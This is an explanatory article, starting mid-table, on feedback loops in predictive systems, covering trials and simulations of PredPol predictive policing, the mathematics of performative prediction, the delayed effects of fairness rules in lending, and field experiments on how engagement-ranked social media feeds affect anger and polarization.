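|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

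The algorithm selected places with more crime, and arrests rose no faster than crime did. In Foothill, there were significantly fewer arrests per crime on days when the algorithm was used. This is evidence against officers arresting people more readily just because the algorithm had marked a place, but it is not conclusive. Officers may have found some of the recorded crimes themselves, and including those in the denominator would hide part of the effect of patrols.

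The comparison by race also offers limited reassurance. Arrests in the boxes made up only about 3 percent of all arrests on the analysts' days and 6 percent on the algorithm's days, so even a large change inside the boxes would barely affect a division's totals. Within the boxes, the Black share of arrests was 48.5 percent on the analysts' days and 55.8 percent on the algorithm's days. Brantingham and colleagues could not distinguish the racial differences in the boxes from chance, but with so few arrests, they also could not rule out a substantial increase.

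The trial compared the algorithm with analysts who might have been biased themselves, so it cannot show that either set of patrols was fair. The findings also apply only to forecasts based on a few property crimes, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues say there may be reason for pessimism if a department bases its forecasts on arrests or on offences that leave officers more discretion. Mohler and Brantingham, who worked on both papers, co-founded PredPol, which is a reason to want independent replication, although they published the arrest counts that make these criticisms possible.

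The trial could easily have missed a slow feedback loop. Crimes that officers found on the algorithm's days entered the same database that the analysts consulted the next morning. If the records gradually became skewed, both the algorithm's and the analysts' maps could become skewed, and comparing them would show little. Each division's trial also lasted less than a year, while the algorithm used a full year of past data.

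The loop might be stronger if a department used the algorithm every day. In Southwest, 62 percent of the algorithm's boxes were in the same places 30 days later, compared with 3 percent of the analysts' boxes. Daily use would therefore send officers back to many of the same blocks, whereas the trial interrupted this pattern by using the analysts' maps about half the time. A better test would assign whole districts to one method for several years and keep their records separate. Researchers would also need a measure of crime that does not depend on police, such as a survey of victims.

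### Whether patrols add records

In the urn model, patrols can only add crime records, but real patrols may also reduce the number of records by preventing crimes. Mohler and colleagues estimated that patrols guided by the algorithm cut crime by 7.4 percent. That estimate may be too high because they compared days with more and less patrol time, and officers have less time to spare on days with more crime. The trial was also too small to establish that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts did.

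A later trial in Pittsburgh provides better evidence. In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) forecast where serious violent crime would occur and had police patrol those hot spots for a year. The patrols alternated weekly between two halves of each of the city's six police zones. Hot spots had 25.3 percent fewer serious violent crimes when they received the extra patrols, a reduction of 24 crimes. Foot patrols accounted for the reduction, while car patrols had no detectable effect.

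Officers made only four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols and the half-hour after each. Two were for minor drug offences and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. So few arrests could hardly start a feedback loop. The department had told officers to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement, so the same forecasts could produce many more arrests in a city where officers had different instructions. The researchers chose serious violent crime partly because people tend to report it whether or not police are present. They did not measure how the patrols affected relations with residents, and an arrest count omits stops and searches.

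Jabri studied the ordinary use of PredPol in a US jurisdiction of more than a million people, which she agreed not to name. In November 2019, its police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used for the forecasts, which changed the boxes that officers received. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes but didn't send them out, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received with similar ones that they no longer received.

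Sending officers to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes. Weaker evidence suggests that recorded traffic incidents increased. Racial disparities in arrests for serious violent crime widened because arrests of White people fell. Disparities also widened for traffic incidents, where the evidence suggests that arrests of Black people rose. The Los Angeles trial found no significant change by race, but Jabri studied a different police force and looked at individual boxes rather than whole divisions.

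These results imply that the direction of a feedback loop depends on the type of crime in the data. If a program learns from traffic incidents, patrols create more records, which attract more patrols. If it learns from burglaries, patrols may prevent some of them, which lowers the next forecast, an example of performative prediction. This prevention weakens the loop but can create a different error, because a place may look safe only while officers are there.

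### When victims report crime unequally

Using only victims' reports would remove the most direct cause of a feedback loop, since the data would no longer include crimes that officers find on patrol, but it would not make the data representative. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, studied this problem with a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. The city's chamber of commerce regularly asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police, so the researchers could estimate victimization and reporting rates for each of 19 districts.

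They generated artificial crimes to match each district's victimisation rate, then removed some to match how often victims there reported crimes. They trained a model similar to PredPol on the rest. Its predicted hot spots shifted away from places with high crime and low reporting, towards places where victims reported more, including some with only medium crime. For example, a district with 1,000 robberies and a reporting rate of 20 percent produces 200 records, while one with 600 robberies and a rate of 50 percent produces 300. The second district looks more dangerous, so the first gets too few patrols. This happens without any feedback, and the urn repair cannot correct it because it doesn't change residents' reports.

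The direction of this bias is hard to guess. Victims in the United States reported 63 percent of robberies to police but only 25 percent of rapes and sexual assaults, according to a 2018 government survey. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which victims reported 44 percent of assaults where both people were Black, and only 25 to 33 percent for other racial combinations. This is surprising because many people in mostly Black neighbourhoods distrust the police, which might be expected to lower reporting there. A department could try to correct its data with a survey of victims, but few surveys are large enough to give reliable rates for each district.

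### Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with the simpler hot spot maps that police would probably use without it. These maps show where crimes were densest over either the previous month or at least a year. The study simulated 300 days of patrols using real crime records from Baltimore. An officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, so three officers together had an 87.5 percent chance. The crimes that officers detected went into the data for the next day's forecast.

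They ran eight versions of the simulation, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without residents' reports, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults. PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. But patrols became more unequal between neighbourhoods over time in all eight versions under PredPol, compared with six under maps based on the previous month and three under maps based on the longer period. PredPol's advantage might therefore not last in a longer simulation.

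The direction of the racial bias was unexpected. When PredPol used all crime records, patrols in most versions drifted towards White neighbourhoods. When it used only aggravated assaults, they drifted towards Black ones. Despite the drift towards White neighbourhoods, Black neighbourhoods received more police on average in most of the simulations.

These results are compatible with the Oakland study because the two measured different things. Lum and Isaac compared police records with an outside estimate of drug use. Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes, so they counted any bias already in those records as a real difference in crime. They also assumed that patrols prevented no crimes and that residents everywhere reported 40 percent of them, which excludes the differences in reporting that Akpinar and colleagues studied. Their simulation is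 best read as evidence that the bias a loop adds can go in either direction, depending on the data and the city. It also shows that replacing PredPol with an ordinary hot spot map would not necessarily remove the loop.

### Use and bans

Oakland's police considered PredPol after their head of research learned about it at a conference in 2014, but they turned it down, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. Los Angeles stopped using it in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing the same year. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023.

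Police still use other forecasting systems. Baltimore's department adopted predictive policing around 2018, and Semsar and colleagues write that the city now uses AI more in law enforcement. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban applies to predictions about individuals, so it generally does not cover programs that forecast crime by place, as PredPol did.

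## Mathematical models of people who respond to predictions

PredPol's forecasts sent officers to places where their presence could prevent or uncover the crimes the program was meant to predict. Banks, hospitals and schools have the same problem when they act on predictions about people. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem a general mathematical form.

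Developers usually assume that their data come from a fixed distribution, meaning that each combination of features and outcomes keeps turning up equally often. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. If *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, then *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of data that appears once an organisation uses that model. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data it helps to bring about:

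PR(*θ*) = average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Here *ℓ* is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about one case. Because *θ* appears twice, changing the model changes both its predictions and the data used to test them.

### An accurate model that doubles defaults

Suppose a bank charges more interest when it predicts more defaults, and the higher payments cause some borrowers to default. For simplicity, assume all borrowers are alike, so the model is a single number, the predicted default rate. Suppose also that the true rate is 10 percent plus half the predicted rate.

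Before the bank used predictions, 10 percent of borrowers defaulted, so the first model predicts 10 percent. The bank raises its interest rate accordingly, and 15 percent default. It retrains the model on the new records, the model predicts 15 percent, and 17.5 percent default. The predictions keep rising by smaller and smaller steps towards 20 percent, where they level off because a prediction of 20 percent leads to a default rate of 10 percent plus half of 20 percent, which is also 20 percent.

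This model is performatively stable, meaning that retraining leaves it unchanged. It also correctly predicts that 20 percent of borrowers will default. But its predictions double the number of defaults, from 100 to 200 among every 1,000 borrowers.

An accuracy test cannot detect this harm because it compares predictions with outcomes that already include the model's effect. The records would look the same if 20 percent of borrowers had been going to default anyway. The model would even appear to be improving, because its error shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2.5 and then towards zero while defaults rise.

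To see the harm, the bank needs to know what would have happened without the model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework always assumes that some model is in use, so it cannot define the effect of deploying a model rather than using none.

The same problem can arise in medicine. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the model predicts death, the patient may die as a result, and the death will count as a correct prediction.

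An experiment could reveal the effect. If the bank set interest for half its borrowers as if their risk were 5 percent, and for the other half as if it were 15 percent, then 12.5 percent of the first group and 17.5 percent of the second would default. Raising the prediction by 10 points therefore adds 5 points to the default rate, and extrapolating to a prediction of zero gives the original 10 percent. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes tests of this kind, modelled on randomised trials, that developers could run while they are still collecting data.

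Another repair is to predict default separately for each interest rate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this might solve the interest problem. The bank could then see that a lower rate would prevent defaults. The repair works only if similar borrowers in the data paid different rates, and it does not stop applicants from changing their behaviour to get a better score.

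### The optimal model can be worse for borrowers

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all possible models, but it need not be stable. Suppose the bank measures error by the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The stable prediction of 20 percent has an average squared error of 0.16. A prediction of zero would be wrong about the 10 percent of borrowers who still default, but its error would be only 0.10 because fewer borrowers would default.

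In this example, the optimal model also happens to be the best one for borrowers. Suppose instead that the true default rate were 40 percent plus half the predicted rate. The stable prediction would be 80 percent. The optimal prediction would be 100 percent, which would raise defaults to 90 percent but again lower the error from 0.16 to 0.10. A model can reduce its performative risk by making people more predictable, and people who almost always default are easy to predict. A bank that cares about its borrowers would have to include their losses in the objective.

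Kehrenberg and colleagues note that an optimal model is usually much harder to find than a stable one. A developer can check that a model is stable using only the data that arise when that model is in use, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to every alternative.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

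*εβ* / *γ* < 1

The three constants describe the people and the loss:

- *ε* is the sensitivity of the data, or how far the distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the average distance that one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
- *β* is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.
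- *γ* is the minimum curvature of the loss. A large *γ* means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model, so a small change in the data cannot move that model far.

The condition comes from comparing two models whose parameters differ by a distance *d*. The data they produce differ by at most *εd*, which changes the slope of the loss by at most *εβd*. Because the loss has a curvature of at least *γ*, the models that best fit the two sets of data differ by at most *εβd*/*γ*. If *εβ*/*γ* is below 1, each round of retraining brings the models closer together. In the bank example, *β* and *γ* are both 2 and *ε* is one half, so the distance to the stable prediction halves every round.

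If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points to the default rate instead of half a point, the predictions would climb from 10 percent to 22, 36 and 54 percent, and reach 100 percent three rounds later. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining is no longer guaranteed to settle when *εβ*/*γ* is 1 or more, though it sometimes can. The urn model of policing with equal crime rates resembled a case where the value is exactly 1, because each forecast reproduced itself without correction.

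A cleverer method than retraining might not help. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once *εβ*/*γ* exceeds 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing only their own. No efficient method is known for that problem in general. The result holds even for a squared loss and data that shift linearly with the model's parameters, but it concerns the hardest cases, and many real ones may be easier.

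### Predictions that go round in circles

Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose 40 percent of a hospital's discharged patients are readmitted, but follow-up calls cut this to 20 percent. The hospital makes the calls whenever a model predicts a risk of at least 30 percent. The model predicts 40 percent, so the hospital calls the patients and 20 percent return. After being retrained on those records, the model predicts 20 percent, so the hospital stops calling and 40 percent return. If the hospital always retrains on only the latest records, this cycle never ends.

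Online learning, in which a model updates repeatedly as data arrive, avoids the hardness result, which applies only to finding a single stable model. The regret of an online method is its total loss minus that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, consider an organisation that keeps all the models from *T* rounds of updating and picks one at random each time it needs one. They proved that, on the data this mixture produces, no single model could beat it by more than the regret divided by *T* on average. For many common methods, this bound shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The proof does not restrict how people respond, so it covers abrupt changes at a threshold.

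In the hospital example, retraining on all the records collected so far can solve the problem. The successive predictions are then 40, 30, 26.7, 30, 28 and 30 percent, and they converge to 30. The hospital makes the calls about half the time, and about 30 percent of patients return on average. No fixed prediction would have fitted these records noticeably better.

This is still a poor result for patients, since calling everyone would have kept readmissions at 20 percent. Farina and Perdomo argue that their theorem helps explain why common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops, but it does so only in the sense that the organisation has no reason to keep changing its predictions. The loop in the bank example also stops by itself, but defaults have doubled by then.

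### How a fair lending rule can lower credit scores

The people whom a model assesses can also change in ways that matter more to them than to the model's accuracy. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied what happens to borrowers' credit scores after a bank adopts a fairness rule. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability *p*, the expected change is

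75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150

This is negative when *p* is below two thirds, so a loan to such a person does harm on average.

The bank has a different cut-off. If it earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, its expected profit is 5*p* − 4, so it lends only when *p* is at least 80 percent. People whose chance of repaying is between 67 and 80 percent would benefit from loans that the bank refuses. A fairness rule helps a group when the extra loans go to these people, and starts to hurt it when they go to people below 67 percent.

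Suppose a group of 1,000 people contains 200 whose probability of repaying a loan is 90 percent, 200 for whom it is 70 percent and 600 for whom it is 50 percent. A second group is nine times as large, and the law requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. The bank earns so much from good borrowers in the larger group that it would rather make bad loans to the smaller group than turn those borrowers away. The table shows how the outcome depends on the share of good borrowers in the larger group.

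| Share of the larger group that receives loans | Loans to the smaller group | Average score change in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with no fairness rule | 200 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 400 | +12.0 |
| 60% | 600 | +4.5 |
| 80% | 800 | −3.0 |

At 40 percent, the rule helps the smaller group. At 60 percent, the group's average score still rises, but by less than it would without the rule, and at 80 percent it falls. Without the rule, the bank could not lower the group's average score, because it would refuse everyone whom a loan would hurt on average. This assumes that the ratio of the loss from a default to the gain from repayment is higher for the bank than for the borrower.

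A different rule, called equal opportunity, requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group's members who would repay. This can reduce lending to a disadvantaged group. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each. In A, 300 people are certain to repay and 700 are certain to default. In B, 600 people have a 90 percent chance of repaying and 400 have a 50 percent chance. With no rule, the bank lends to the 300 in A and the 600 in B. These loans go to everyone in A who would repay, but to only 73 percent of those in B who would. The cheapest way for the bank to equalise these shares is to refuse 81 of the 300 safe borrowers in A.

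Liu and colleagues ran a simulation with 301,536 real credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, a rule requiring equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. The equal opportunity rule changed that average by about as much as lending for profit alone. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, neither rule lowered the average, because the bank lent more cautiously to everyone.

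The case for such rules is stronger when the bank underestimates a group's chance of repaying. Suppose label bias in its records leads the bank to estimate a 75 percent chance for some borrowers when their true chance is 85 percent. The bank refuses them, although the loans would benefit both sides, and a rule that makes it lend more can correct the mistake. Liu and colleagues conclude that such measurement errors narrow the range of cases in which fairness rules cause harm.

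They also suggest that the bank directly maximise the disadvantaged group's score gain while accepting a limited loss of profit. In the table's example, the bank would make exactly 400 loans if it accepted a large enough loss. But it would need to know how loans affect people. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank knows this, and that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method that needs no formula for these effects, as long as someone can measure them later.

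### When fairer lending also pays

Extra lending can benefit the bank too. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends the lending model to a second round, in which the bank applies the same rule to people whose scores have changed.

Suppose a bank expects to break even on a loan to a borrower with an 80 percent chance of repaying. If the borrower repays, their score rises to a level that corresponds to an 85 percent chance of repaying next time, and the next loan earns the bank 0.25 units on average. If the borrower defaults, the bank refuses the next application and loses nothing more. Making the first loan is therefore worth an average of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 units in the second round. If the bank refuses the first loan, the borrower stays at the break-even point, and the next loan earns nothing on average.

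Valdrighi and colleagues proved that when repayment raises scores in this way, a bank that gives fairness little or no weight could give it more and leave both itself and the worse-off group at least as well off. This holds for fairness rules that help the worse-off group without cutting loans to anyone. Rules that only narrow the gap between groups may also lead the bank to refuse some good borrowers in the better-off group, so the gain from one group has to outweigh the loss from the other.

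The comparison counts only the second round, so it leaves out what the bank loses on the first loans. That loss is tiny for borrowers just below the break-even point but grows as the bank lends to riskier people.

The result also depends on how the bank measures its costs. If it counts refusing someone who would have repaid as an error, a default can improve its figures, because the default lowers the borrower's score and so makes refusing that person next time look more clearly correct. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore warn that a gain for the lender does not show that borrowers are better off.

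### Users who leave

People who get poor service may simply stop using it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service that retrains on data from its current users. If *λ*<sub>*k*</sub> is the number of users from group *k*, *R*<sub>*k*</sub> their average loss, *ν* the share who stay at that loss and *b*<sub>*k*</sub> the number of new arrivals, then

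next *λ*<sub>*k*</sub> = *λ*<sub>*k*</sub> × *ν*(*R*<sub>*k*</sub>) + *b*<sub>*k*</sub>

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join every month, and the share of each group's users who leave every month equals the error rate for that group. A group with a 10 percent error rate settles at 10,000 users, while one with a 20 percent error rate settles at 5,000. The smaller group then supplies a third of the training data, so the next model is likely to serve it even worse.

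Two groups of users can become unequal even if they start out equal. Suppose a service has one setting for everyone, which one group wants at −1 and the other at +1, and the service uses the average of what its current users want. With equal numbers, the setting is 0, and both groups are equally dissatisfied. Hashimoto and colleagues showed that this balance is unstable if the loss is the squared distance from the preferred setting and a share e<sup>−loss</sup> of users stay. If one group happens to gain a few extra users, the setting moves slightly towards them, so more of them stay and more of the others leave. The difference in size between the groups grows by about 10 percent in each early round, and the setting ends up almost exactly where one group wants it.

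Their remedy is to train the model for a worst case instead of the average. The training ignores cases with a loss below some level and gives extra weight to those with the largest losses, which are more likely to come from a badly served group. The developer needs to know only the smallest share of users that a group might make up, not who belongs to which group.

The researchers tested the new method on a program that suggests the next word as a person types. They trained ten versions of the program, half of them with the new method, on tweets in different mixtures of African American English and standard American English. Online workers then typed out tweets in one of the two dialects and reported, in 1,000 responses, how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the program. For the African American English tweets, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0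 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 70 to 85 percent. Both measures fell slightly for standard English.

The researchers used the workers' answers to simulate how the user population would change, and did not observe anyone leaving a service. They also assigned workers to a dialect instead of recruiting people who spoke it. They warn against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the cases with high losses may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination. Unusual or malicious data can also produce high losses.

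A fairness rule helps keep users only if it addresses the reason they leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) found that common fairness rules can make a group shrink faster when they equalise something other than what makes people leave. For instance, if people leave a lender because it misjudges them, equal approval rates may not keep them.

### Applicants who change what the model sees

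Some people stay but change their behaviour to get a better score. A loan applicant might close a credit card before applying. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys more books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because people target the measure itself.

In Perdomo and colleagues' model of this behaviour, each applicant weighs a lower predicted risk against the cost of changing a feature *x*. If the model gives that feature a weight *θ*, and changing it from *x* to *x*′ costs (*x*′ − *x*)²/(2*ε*), the best choice is

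*x*′ = *x* − *εθ*

The applicant keeps changing the feature until the effort of a further change would outweigh the benefit. A larger *ε* makes changes easier, so people make larger ones. It also determines how strongly the data respond to the predictive model, and retraining converges if *ε* is small enough. The mathematical model assumes that these changes do not affect whether anyone repays, which fits an applicant who hides a debt but not one who pays it off.

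The formula also gives everyone the same cost, but some applicants have spare savings or a financial adviser and others do not. If a change costs group B four times as much as it costs group A, members of B will change their features a quarter as much. For example, if members of A raise their scores by 40 points, members of B will raise theirs by 10.

Suppose the bank wants to lend to people whose score would be at least 600 without these changes. If the groups are the same size and have similar scores, the average increase is 25 points, so a bank that retrains without considering group membership will raise its threshold to 625. Members of A then need an original score of only 585, while members of B need 615, although a threshold of 600 would have treated the two groups alike before anyone changed anything. Some reliable applicants in B are refused loans that go to less reliable applicants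 in A.

A bank could respond by dropping features that are easy to change, though this may make its predictions worse. It could instead give more weight to features that people can improve only by becoming more likely to repay. Even then, applicants with little money may find it hardest to improve those features.

### What researchers have measured

Most of these studies combine real data with assumed behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues took applicants' features from a real credit dataset but calculated their responses from the formula above. Liu and colleagues, and later Valdrighi and colleagues, used real credit scores but assumed how much a loan would change them. The studies are good evidence that certain effects can occur and of their direction, but their estimates of size are only as reliable as the assumptions.

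There is much less research on live systems. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) used real data from Germany's public employment service to illustrate mathematical limits on how wrong a model can be. If the service offers training to people with a high predicted risk of long unemployment, and the training works, the predictions help prevent some of the unemployment they forecast. The limits don't measure whether job seekers are better or worse off.

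Farina and Perdomo cite a study of public schools in Wisconsin, where a model predicts which students will graduate. They report that the chance of graduating jumps at a cut-off in the predicted probability, with students just below it more likely to graduate than those just above. Schools often offer extra help to students below such a cut-off, so the jump suggests that acting on the prediction changed the outcome. Farina and Perdomo do not give the size of the jump or its margin of error, so their account does not show how strong the effect was.

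The earlier evidence from bail judges and Jabri's study of patrols is more direct, but it covers only a single step from decision to outcome. Without data from several rounds of retraining, it cannot show whether an effect grows, fades or settles.

A lender could measure more of the feedback loop by running a long trial, like the one suggested earlier for policing, with a different version of its model in each region. Comparing the regions would show how strongly borrowers respond to the model, which is what *ε* measures. To find out whether the model did harm, the lender would also need a region with no model.

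## Systems that learn from their users' reactions and their own output

Recommender systems, the programs that select which posts, videos or products each user sees, learn from users' reactions. A social media platform can record within seconds whether a user clicked on a post, while a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Recommender systems optimize a proxy for what users want, and their selections affect the data they learn from next, so an error in the objective can grow.

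### A recommender's cycle

Many recommenders describe each user and each item with a list of numbers learned from past behaviour. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give a simple version, in which the predicted score of item *i* for user *u* is

*s*(*u*, *i*) = *p*<sub>*u*</sub> · *q*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *p*<sub>*u*</sub> is the user's list, *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the item's, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the first number stands for romance and the second for comedy. A user with the list (0.9, 0.2) gets a score of 0.74 for a film with the list (0.8, 0.1) and 0.27 for one with (0.1, 0.9).

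The system ranks items by score, shows the user the top ones, records the user's reactions and retrains on them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, reposts and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The reactions used as training labels are selective because users can react only to posts they have seen.

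Engagement is an imperfect proxy for value. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so recommenders learn mostly from emotional reactions. Suppose a user clicks on 12 percent of angry posts and 10 percent of calm ones, but would say afterwards that only the calm ones were worth reading. Ranking by clicks fills the feed with angry posts. The feedback loop can make this worse if the user starts following angry accounts, or if calm writers lose their audience and stop posting. A better objective would not fix everything immediately, because the system would have few recent reactions to calm posts to learn from.

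### Popularity bias

The cycle can concentrate attention on a few items even if nobody's tastes change. In popularity bias, items near the top of a list get more attention and so more clicks, which keep them near the top. In the MusicLab experiment, run by Salganik, Dodds and Watts and summarised by Lerman, people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, but which ones varied widely between identical copies of the site. A song's quality, as judged by a control group, was a poor guide to its success, though the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

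Popularity bias can also drive creators away. In an example from De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform has two groups of 100 users and one group of 10. If we read their relevance scores as chances of engagement, each user in the large groups has a 90 percent chance of engaging with creator A's work. Each user in the small group has a 90 percent chance of engaging with creator B's work and a 20 percent chance with A's. A platform that shows each user the best match gives B 10 of its 210 recommendations, or about 5 percent. Creators in the example tend to quit when their share is below 10 percent, so B leaves and the small group is left with A's work.

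The platform could probably keep B by also showing B's work to 18 people in the second large group, who each have a 40 percent chance of engaging with it. It would then expect 180 engagements per round, compared with 182 if B left, so a platform that counted only engagement would let B leave. Keeping B helps the small group but slightly lowers total engagement, whereas De Pasquale and colleagues argue that fairness can improve a system's performance over time.

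Guaranteeing every creator the same minimum exposure would force the platform to promote a third creator whose work hardly anyone likes. Setting each creator's minimum according to how relevant their work is to users avoids this.

### Preference change

Recommendations may also alter what people want or believe. De Pasquale and colleagues represent a user's opinion as a number *x* between 0 and 1, and the stance of the recommended content as *r*. After each recommendation, the opinion becomes

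next *x* = (1 − *α*)*x* + *αr*

where *α* sets how strongly content influences the user. To maximise engagement, the recommender shows content with *r* = 1 to anyone above 0.5 and *r* = 0 to everyone else.

If *α* is 0.1 and two users start at 0.55 and 0.45, they are at about 0.84 and 0.16 after ten recommendations and keep moving towards 1 and 0. If the platform instead picks a stance at random for a fifth of its recommendations, the average stance shown to the first user is 0.9, so that user's opinion tends to settle around 0.9 rather than 1. In the researchers' simulation, more random content reduced both polarization and engagement. Choosing varied content that still suits the user in other ways should reduce engagement less.

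The model assumes that content persuades people and that they engage only with what they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes engage with posts out of anger. Popularity bias can occur even if both assumptions are false, so evidence of one effect is not evidence of the other.

Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems with feedback, offers a way to counteract such loops. The platform sets a target, such as a minimum exposure for local news, and adjusts the ranking whenever it falls behind:

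adjusted score = predicted score + *γ* × shortfall

If local news should have appeared 50 times by now but has appeared 40 times, and *γ* is 0.01, each local news item gets a boost of 0.1. The boost disappears once local news reaches its target. This controls what users see, but someone still has to choose the target and find out whether meeting it helps users.

### What engagement ranking selects

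To see what Twitter's ranking algorithm favours, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18, so predicted engagement was a poor measure of which political tweets users said they wanted.

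Asking users what they want may not solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with a larger pool might find civil posts from political opponents that users would welcome.

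### Field experiments on attitudes

A feed can select angry posts without measurably changing its users' politics. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly over three months. The chronological feed also showed them more political and untrustworthy content than the usual feed, so it was not healthier in every respect.

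Turning off a feed algorithm may not reverse its effect on users' political views. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one shifted views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Moving existing users of the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on their views.

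One likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off would miss this effect. Only about 1,200 participants had started with the chronological feed, however, and people who choose it may respond differently from others. The direction of the effect reflects X's algorithm in 2023, which favoured conservative posts. Neither switch changed affective polarization, or hostility towards the opposing party.

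Changing people's exposure to specific kinds of content did affect polarization. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension and a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties. For a week, they showed some of their 1,256 participants on X fewer of these posts and others more. On a scale from 0 to 100, feelings towards the other party became 2.1 degrees warmer among those who saw fewer and 2.5 degrees colder among those who saw more, though the margins of error were almost as large as the effects.

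The study found no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent on X. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. This suggests that engagement ranking may promote hostility partly by promoting political posts in general.

The largest of these tests outside the companies lasted six months, around the 2024 US election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X. Some promoted constructive posts, and one added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees out of 100. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy for the other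 side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news.

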